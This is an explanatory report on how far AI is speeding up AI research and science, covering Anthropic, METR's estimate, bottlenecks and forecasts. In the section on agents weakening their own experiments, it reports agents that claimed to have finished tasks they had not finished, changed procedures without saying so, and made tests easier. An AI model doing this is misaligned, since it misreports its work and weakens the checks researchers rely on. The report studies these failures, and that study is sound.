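The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

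Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. People also write different code when coding takes less effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic cites them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so counting them as four years saved would be misleading.

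Other examples involve necessary work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without changing the program's results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic can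 train its real models 52 times as fast.

A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how far this supervision closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

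Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It selected 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

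The comparison favors Claude because the researcher had made a mistake at every one of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one in ten of the researcher's decisions were a mistake and the rest were strong choices, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). The rise from 51% to 64% is still good evidence of improvement, since the models faced the same moments.

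Anthropic concludes that people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

### Which jobs still need people

*ZGCM-1*, which presents an open model for mathematics and search, reports more detailed ratings of its developers' own use of AI. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of work on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team then discussed the ratings and agreed on a level for each kind. At level 3, AI adapts routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4, it needs people only to set the objectives, and at level 5, it sets those too.

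| Kind of work | Average rating | Lowest and highest | Level agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | 4.0 | 3–5 | 4 |
| Deploying the model | 3.8 | 2–4 | 4 |
| Writing low-level programs for the chips | 3.7 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Managing the computing cluster | 3.6 | 2–4 | 3 |
| Evaluating the model | 3.6 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Finding data | 3.2 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Generating synthetic data | 3.1 | 3–4 | 3 |
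| Cleaning data | 2.6 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Designing the software for training and running models | 2.6 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | 2.0 | 1–3 | 2 |
| Designing the model's architecture | 1.9 | 1–3 | 2 |

The small differences mean little, but the gap between running experiments and designing models is large. At level 2, an agent can train several versions of a model and report which does best, but people decide which versions to try. Nobody gave either kind of design work more than a 3, and only one of the 99 ratings was a 5.

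The contributors disagreed most about finding data, which six rated 4, two rated 2 and one rated 1. Seven gave evaluation a 4, but one gave it a 1. Evaluation is difficult partly because a model can share the blind spots of the tests it is checking. The team built 2,503 short tests with help from language models, and found that when the models revised the tests alone, they could repeat earlier assumptions and miss related errors. Human experts had to settle disagreements and approve the important changes.

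These are nine people's opinions of their own workflow in developing a model far smaller than the leading ones. But they agree with Anthropic's account and with TasteVal's finding that models can design efficient experiments on a problem they are given.

Broader comparisons need a common list of tasks, which Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to provide. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its tasks for computer researchers are too vague to use for tracking automation. Epoch's version divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks in six categories. One category covers operations, such as watching a training run for problems and repairing a large computer cluster.

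Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic's coding, which it describes as directed and reviewed by engineers, would rate about 3 or 4.

Epoch acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. Even with perfect ratings, the share of tasks that AI has automated could be a poor guide to the speed of research, because under Amdahl's law the speedup depends on how much time the remaining tasks take. The list could also include tasks that an AI company would no longer need. Epoch's example is writing a memo to summarise findings, which might be unnecessary if AI systems shared results in some other way.

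### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, investigated whether all this labour has made models improve faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

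The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Outsiders normally see a model only when a company launches it, but for this estimate METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

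METR also considered other evidence in reaching its overall conclusion. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

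Together, these estimates imply that progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.72, and the pace without it would be about 1.18. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 Risk Report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research compared with what it would be without AI. METR's estimate of a doubled pace doesn't contradict that, because it compares the current pace with the past.

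According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of its August report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" the company had exceeded two overall. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

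Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

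There are some reasons to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But METR needs companies' cooperation for future assessments, and it admits that criticising redactions could affect its access.

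### How the estimate could be wrong

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa describes another uncertainty, which comes from the scale itself. Benchmarks can show that a new model solves harder tasks, but not how much harder those tasks are. The index therefore has to assume how difficulty is distributed, and a scale that spreads out the hardest tasks makes recent progress look faster. The estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the choices METR made in the analysis. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

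The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR thinks Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. If a more normal rate for the earlier period had been 13 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be an acceleration of about 1.5 times.

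A single jump can also look like a lasting change. Suppose a new training method adds 9 points once, in a year when the index would otherwise have risen by 10. The index would rise by 19 that year, but by only 10 the next. METR considered a lasting change more plausible in light of the newer unreleased models, but a year is a short time to establish a trend.

Even if the acceleration is real, much of it could have causes other than AI labour. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it tested. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appear to be the cause. A new kind of model can therefore change the pace of progress whether people or AI write the code. At Anthropic, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Others pointed to AI, and staff disagreed on how much it had contributed.

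Moving computing power from safety work to making models more capable could also speed up progress. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

The true figure could also be higher than METR's estimate, for example if Anthropic is closer to automating research than METR realises. The figure concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. OpenAI found that its models do worse on employees' work than on METR's original tasks, which is a good reason for caution.

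### How much faster do researchers work?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work than METR found in the company's models. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In informal Slack polls in October, the average answer for the best internal model was about 12 times.

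| What someone measured at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 |
| Researchers' own estimates of their output, March 2026 | 4 times | Working without AI |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Working without AI |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

These figures could all be roughly right, because building better models takes more than labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

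A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If compute grows at rate *c* and efficiency at rate *a*, the combined rate is *c* + *a*. To double the combined rate without changing *c*, efficiency must grow at 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old rate. This multiple is 3 if compute and efficiency had been growing equally fast, and 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

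Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, discovering improvements 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's best guess for the current speedup is about 10 times, and she notes that the Slack polls gave a similar figure. She means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to each other, which is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

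The answer depends heavily on the second step. If discovery were proportional to the cube root of labour, doubling labour would increase discovery by only 26%, and researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast. If labour mattered more than compute, with an exponent of two-thirds, about 3 to 5 times as fast would be enough. The agreement with the polls is so only weak support, especially as staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

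Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below four times, and outsiders have also doubted the survey figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and added that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

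People may also confuse speed with value. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published the same month, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A researcher who finishes three analyses in the time one used to take hasn't tripled the value of her work if the two extra analyses matter less than the one she would have done anyway.

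Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using the eightfold increase in code. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model he tried. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree. If engineers now merge a lot of code that wasn't worth writing by hand, as the 800 fixes suggest, the real gain could be smaller.

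Faster coding can speed up research by making more experiments practical. In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Trying more ideas gives a company more chances to find a good one, provided it has enough compute to test them.

### Did the successors need specialised tools?

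Most of this labour comes from general models. Claude writes training code, but it also answers customers' questions and helps biologists, and nobody designed it solely for AI research. Still, when it fixes a program for an engineer, it does one bounded part of the research under human direction, so in that role it is an intermediate research tool. The evidence from Anthropic therefore supports a staged path in which AI first helps with parts of research and later does more of it, but doesn't show that developers first had to build a separate, specialised system for each part.

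Ordinary specialised software remains useful to these general agents. The ZGCM-1 team and its agents developed a package of commands that let the agents start training jobs, read error logs and change each job's resources. In one case, agents measured how data moved through the storage system and adjusted the training software, which made training substantially faster. The agents could act reliably through the package, but the language model still did the reasoning.

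METR's findings fit the claim that later AI systems would arrive later or cost more without AI labour. There is little evidence here for the stronger claim that nobody could build them without earlier systems, since Anthropic was already building capable models when AI wrote only a few percent of its merged code. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speedup from AI by hiring any number of people.

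Faster progress in general models can also help research agents in other fields. Robin, one such agent, used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate hypotheses about eye disease, and its developers could switch to a better model without waiting for a specialised biology system. However, models that get better at well-specified tasks may not improve as much at choosing hypotheses.

A direct test of dependence would have similar teams build the same small model with and without AI. METR has run trials of this kind with software developers on shorter tasks, but in February 2026 it reported that many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so trials with the remaining volunteers would underestimate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered,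 and it couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

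## What could hold back the step from tools to autonomous research?

AI tools can make many parts of a research project much faster without being able to carry out the whole project on their own. The remaining parts then take up most of the time, and they tend to be the difficult ones, such as waiting for an experiment, deciding whether it worked and choosing what to do next.

### How much can faster tools speed up a project?

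Amdahl's law, which comes from work on computers with many processors, shows how much the slow parts matter. If tools speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 weeks of reading, coding and analysis and 20 weeks of laboratory work. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast, that part takes 0.8 weeks. The whole project still takes 20.8 weeks, so it is only about 4.8 times as fast.

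| Share of the work sped up | Tools 10 times faster | Tools 100 times faster | Tools instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once tools are fast, extending them to more of the work helps far more than making them even faster. Gwern gives this as one reason to expect tools to become agents. However, the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate.

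The calculation assumes that the project keeps the same steps. If better analysis lets the researchers do half as many experiments, the project takes 10.8 weeks and is 9.3 times faster. If they instead need five extra weeks to check the AI's work, it takes 25.8 weeks and is only 3.9 times faster.

### Is progress on checkable tasks enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect agents to keep making AI systems faster and more efficient, because these gains are easy to measure. They don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Researchers also have to abandon failed approaches and try unconventional ones, often without clear signs of whether they are succeeding.

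In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task" because researchers don't understand human creativity well enough to design clear tests for it. He also warns that a company could say its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only suggested many small changes and kept the ones that raised a score. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a much larger achievement.

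Even if agents learned good judgement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that other bottlenecks might appear, including a shortage of computing power, the need for data from real experiments, and problems nobody has noticed yet. For example, few people realised how important good practice tasks were for reinforcement learning until they proved useful, though companies turned out to be able to build them. Surprises like this are reasonable to expect, but how much they will matter is hard to predict.

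Coordination could be one obstacle. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. That could change if AI suddenly supplied a huge number of researchers, because some experiments can't start until others finish. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a long decline in patents per person, but that is weak evidence about AI research because the number and speed of researchers could change so much.

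Anthropic gives two replies in *When AI builds itself*. The first is that brilliant ideas are rare in AI research, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. The second is that "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and recognise dead ends, may be a skill that models lack for a while and then learn, as they did with explaining jokes.

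Anthropic also expects progress to accelerate even if Claude never learns good research taste. If choosing a direction used to take 5% of a researcher's time and Claude does everything else, that person could direct up to 20 times as much work. This assumes the researcher can make 20 times as many decisions just as well, which seems doubtful when each one requires thinking about unfamiliar results.

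Reviewing AI's work could become the next bottleneck, as Anthropic acknowledges. It now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service, so AI can take over only part of the checking.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much progress depends on judgement. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle this, because its estimate of faster progress is for well-specified tasks, where Narayanan and Kapoor also expect rapid gains. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, such as dropping good ideas after poor tests, show that judgement is still a problem on open questions. If models that were developed with very little human direction also improved quickly on open questions, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's view.

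### Waiting for nature

Outside mathematics and computing, running experiments may be a larger obstacle than judgement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas abundant and cheap to produce, while testing them remains slow and costly.

One of its examples is Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-generating system. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, ranking the team's own first. Starting with that idea could have saved them years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five was right.

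In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but very limited evidence. If the two drugs that worked were a random pair from the five, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The drugs would also need much more testing before doctors could use them for this purpose.

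The speed of a test affects how quickly an agent can learn from its mistakes. Suppose there are about 1,000 possible explanations and each test rules out half of those that remain, so ten tests in a row are enough to find the right one. If each test takes a computer five minutes, as checking a proof might, the search takes 50 minutes. If each test takes three months, as a biology experiment might, it takes two and a half years. Researchers could test all 1,000 explanations at once and finish in three months, but they would need 1,000 experiments instead of ten.

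Biological tests are also less conclusive than formal proof checks. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, there is hardly any reason to check it again, but Zitnik and her co-authors describe the feedback from biological tests as sparse, delayed and noisy. For example, a hypothesis might have a 10% chance of being true, and a test might give a positive result 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result would raise the chance only to 31%. Raising it above 95% would take four independent positive results, which is a year of work if the tests take three months each and run one after another.

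| Field | How researchers can test an idea | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker, in seconds or minutes | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Machine learning | A training run, often in hours or days | Whether the result holds for larger models |
| Psychology | An online experiment with volunteers | Whether people behave the same way elsewhere |
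| Materials science | A calculation in hours, then synthesis that can take months | Whether anyone can manufacture the material |
| Medicine | Laboratory tests, then clinical trials that can take 10–15 years | Rare or delayed side effects |

Autonomous research could therefore arrive years apart in different fields, even if they all use the same models. Results in mathematics and computing can be checked quickly, which also lets developers generate training data faster. A biology agent might produce equally good ideas but have far fewer chances to learn which were right.

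Researchers can sometimes choose problems that are easier to test. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that designs experiments, collects data from people, compares theories and revises them. It doesn't need a physical laboratory because volunteers can take part online. In biology, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) uses short strands of DNA that bind to chosen targets. These are usually faster to work with than proteins, which cells have to produce. When the strands began sticking to the wrong targets, the AI agents identified the problem from the sequencing data and switched to other structures, which restored selectivity.

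Robotic laboratories can also shorten the wait, and Google DeepMind wants governments to invest in them. This would benefit its own business, since more laboratories would make its agents more useful. But it acknowledges that these laboratories suit only some fields and that robots can't make cells grow faster. If growth takes four weeks of a five-week experiment, the experiment would be only 1.25 times faster even if robots did everything else instantly.

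### Agents that weaken their own experiments

A fast test is useful only if the agent carries it out properly. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 attempts to reproduce experiments from 12 areas of machine learning. For each attempt, they wrote a contract specifying the data, the essential parts of the method, the comparisons and the measures of success. They then checked the numbers, the structure of the code, and whether the experiment still tested the original claim.

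The software ran reliably in 93% of the attempts, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) passed every check. The other 17 had one or more of these problems:

| Problem | Attempts affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed to have finished | 16 (53%) | Tested one of three required settings |
| Changed the procedure without reporting it | 6 (20%) | Trained a model from scratch after a download failed |
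| Replaced an essential part of the method | 5 (17%) | Looked up matching text instead of generating an answer |
| Reversed the conclusion by using too small an experiment | 4 (13%) | Found simple networks better than the one under study |
| Gave correct numbers the wrong labels | 2 (7%) | Used non-standard names in the results file |

The unreported changes are especially worrying because a reader could mistake a weaker experiment for the original. If a computer runs out of memory, for example, an agent can safely process fewer images at a time, but if it shrinks the images instead, the program may run smoothly while carrying out a different experiment. Even when Yu and colleagues gave Claude Code equivalent written requirements, it often removed parts of a network or reduced the resolution to get a program to run.

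Six of the 30 attempts contained unreported changes, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Sixteen of the 17 flawed attempts were incomplete, so some of the problems might disappear with more computing power. The attempts were also reproductions of known work, so they could be checked against an original paper, which wouldn't exist for a new discovery.

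More resources may not be enough, though. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests how well agents use experiments to find causes. Increasing one agent's budget 125-fold raised its rate of completely correct answers from 17% to 78%. Even then, the agent ran a controlled experiment, which isolates the effect of one factor, in only 15% of its attempts, while another model ran about nine controlled experiments per attempt.

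A simple change to the software helped much more with this habit. When the researchers limited how much the agent could spend on each request, without changing the model, the share of attempts with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and the share of correct answers from 21% to 64%. Ding and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent claimed success on eight tasks although checks confirmed none of them. The gap between claimed and confirmed success closed when the software required verification. *RIDAR* (2026) applies this idea to research misconduct, with questions such as whether an agent made a test easier after getting a bad result.

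Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, think the underlying problem is in the models. They ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks and identified 45 kinds of failure. Agents often didn't check their conclusions against their evidence or reconsider an approach that wasn't working. The same failures appeared in all eight combinations. But six of these used the same scaffold, and no model was tested with more than one scaffold, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Fei and colleagues also didn't test whether a better scaffold could fix the failures.

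In *ASI-Bench* (2026), agents had more difficulty turning a method into a complete procedure than choosing one. The benchmark's 60 tasks provide different amounts of guidance. When agents had to choose their own methods and plan the work, the best of 18 combinations, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51.6. Removing the suggested method lowered the average score only from 29.1 to 26.6, so a tool that merely recommends methods wouldn't help much.

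### Do agents narrow the range of questions?

Agents could also run sound experiments on too few kinds of question. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models and five ways of organising the agent's work to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. In each run, they gave the agent five related papers and asked for a novel idea. In four of the five set-ups, the agent could search for more papers, but only those available when the original five came out.

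Tang and Yang compared ideas using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They measured how much the ideas in an area differed from one another and from the starting papers. They also looked at later papers written by humans that cited at least one of the starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
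| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less varied than the human papers and about 21% closer to their starting point. The pattern held in nearly every field, though not for variety in mathematics. About 90% of the agents' ideas included a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question.

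Some of the comparisons may make the agents look worse than they are. A human paper can cite earlier work in passing, so it may be more distant from that work partly because it is about something else. The citation score is an estimate based on similar human papers, and this method predicts actual citations only weakly, with a correlation of 0.155. Four of the five models were also fairly small, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the largest gap in variety, so a stronger model doesn't automatically solve the problem.

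Asking several models may not help much either. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four companies for hypotheses that would extend the work in about 100 papers on materials and biology. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model were about as varied as 2.9 completely different ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The comparison didn't include human scientists, so it doesn't show that their hypotheses would have been more varied.

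*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) is more favourable to agents. It compared two agents with human teams that had analysed the same social science question, and at least one agent tried a wider range of approaches than the people did. The question was fixed, however, and Tang and Yang also found plenty of new methods for answering fixed questions. When agents chose their own questions in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), all five runs produced complete papers, but the topics clustered around a few open, well-documented datasets. The instructions encouraged this clustering by asking the agents to start from a technology.

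A narrow range of research questions does more harm if most researchers use the same AI systems. One scientist with conventional ideas does little harm as long as others pursue different ones. But if thousands of agents work on similar questions, neglected problems might remain so even if each project is useful.

### Are present agents built for autonomous discovery?

Bisht and colleagues trace this narrowness and other weaknesses to how developers build and use language models. They limit their four arguments to the natural sciences, leaving out mathematics because it has quick and reliable checks.

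First, AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data and an obvious number to improve. A model can search for battery materials with high conductivity, for example, but someone has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. Second, papers leave out practical knowledge and failed experiments. Third, training on human preferences may bias models towards familiar ideas. Finally, most tests of scientific ability require only a single prediction, whereas scientists have to revise their beliefs over weeks or months as results arrive.

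Some evidence supports the last point. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. The choice of model explained much more of the variation in success than the choice of scaffold. This suggests that the scaffolds in that study made little difference, though better ones might make more. The spending limit in *Causal Discovery Bench* changed an agent's experiments a great deal.

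Records of failed experiments may be easier to supply than the argument suggests. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed experiments as well as successful ones, and it predicted how to make certain crystals more accurately than experienced chemists did. Robotic laboratories can record failures routinely. Google DeepMind describes "skills", short instruction files in which scientists explain their working methods to an agent. These can capture some of what papers omit, though not knowledge that scientists can't put into words. Intermediate tools would therefore help fill two gaps that hold back autonomous systems.

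Bisht and colleagues don't think autonomous AI scientists are impossible. They recommend training agents on detailed simulations, giving them a lasting record of how strongly they believe each hypothesis, and registering hypotheses before testing them. Developers could do all of this with systems based on language models. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that larger models alone will produce autonomous scientists than to expect progress to stop at tools.

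### Could people choose to stop at tools?

Researchers may decide to keep directing the work even if agents become good enough to work without them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that a named researcher answer for every question a project pursues, be able to explain why it is worth pursuing, and have real authority to reject an AI's proposals. Someone would then be accountable for using scarce money and equipment, and for taking risks that affect other people.

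The choice of question also depends on what people value. Evidence can help researchers estimate how many patients a treatment might save, but it can't alone settle whether to study a common mild disease or a rare fatal one. A more capable agent would make better predictions, but this choice would remain. Zitnik and her co-authors likewise expect scientists to choose the experiments.

Agents' unreliability is another reason to keep people involved. Narayanan says an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. In his team's tests, models' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is much more useful if they are always the same 70%, because people then know when to trust it.

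Safety could justify human control even if an agent rarely made mistakes, because one bad decision in work with dangerous viruses could do great harm. Anthropic warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* proposes keeping people in an otherwise automated process as an "epistemic checkpoint", to reinterpret results or impose ethical limits.

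Checkpoints take time, however, and competitors may skip them. Suppose a reviewer needs a day to check each project and works 250 days a year. A laboratory with one reviewer can finish 250 projects a year if it checks them all, or 2,500 if it checks one in ten. If 5% of projects contain a serious error, checking one in ten will miss about 110 flawed projects a year. That might be acceptable when the projects are attempts to speed up a computer program, since a failed attempt does little harm. In drug development, one bad decision could cost more than all the extra projects are worth.

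AI companies have a particularly strong incentive to reduce human involvement. Narayanan notes that many say they are racing towards recursive self-improvement, and a company that waits for people to approve each experiment could fall behind one that doesn't. Rules that apply to every company could reduce this pressure, and so could customers or funders who insist on human review. In fields where safety regulators already require extensive evidence, a company may gain little by skipping a check.

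Human direction could also become a formality. If a researcher has to review hundreds of proposals a day, she may keep the right to reject them but have no time to think about them. An institution could check for this by recording how often people reject or change an agent's plans and how long they spend on each one. A low rejection rate might only mean that the plans are good, so the institution could also include some deliberately flawed plans and see whether anyone stops them.

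## When do forecasters expect each stage?

Most forecasts that give dates for autonomous AI scientists are about AI research, where agents can run experiments on a computer. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group revises its forecasts every few months and explains most of the changes, so readers can see which evidence changed the forecasts and how much they depend on guesses.

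### The milestones

A company has an *Automated Coder* when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group also forecasts *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

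The first two definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so people may still be useful after a company passes the milestone. Suppose AI alone could produce 20 new features a month, the engineers alone could produce one, and the two together could produce 25. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but without them it would produce five fewer features a month.

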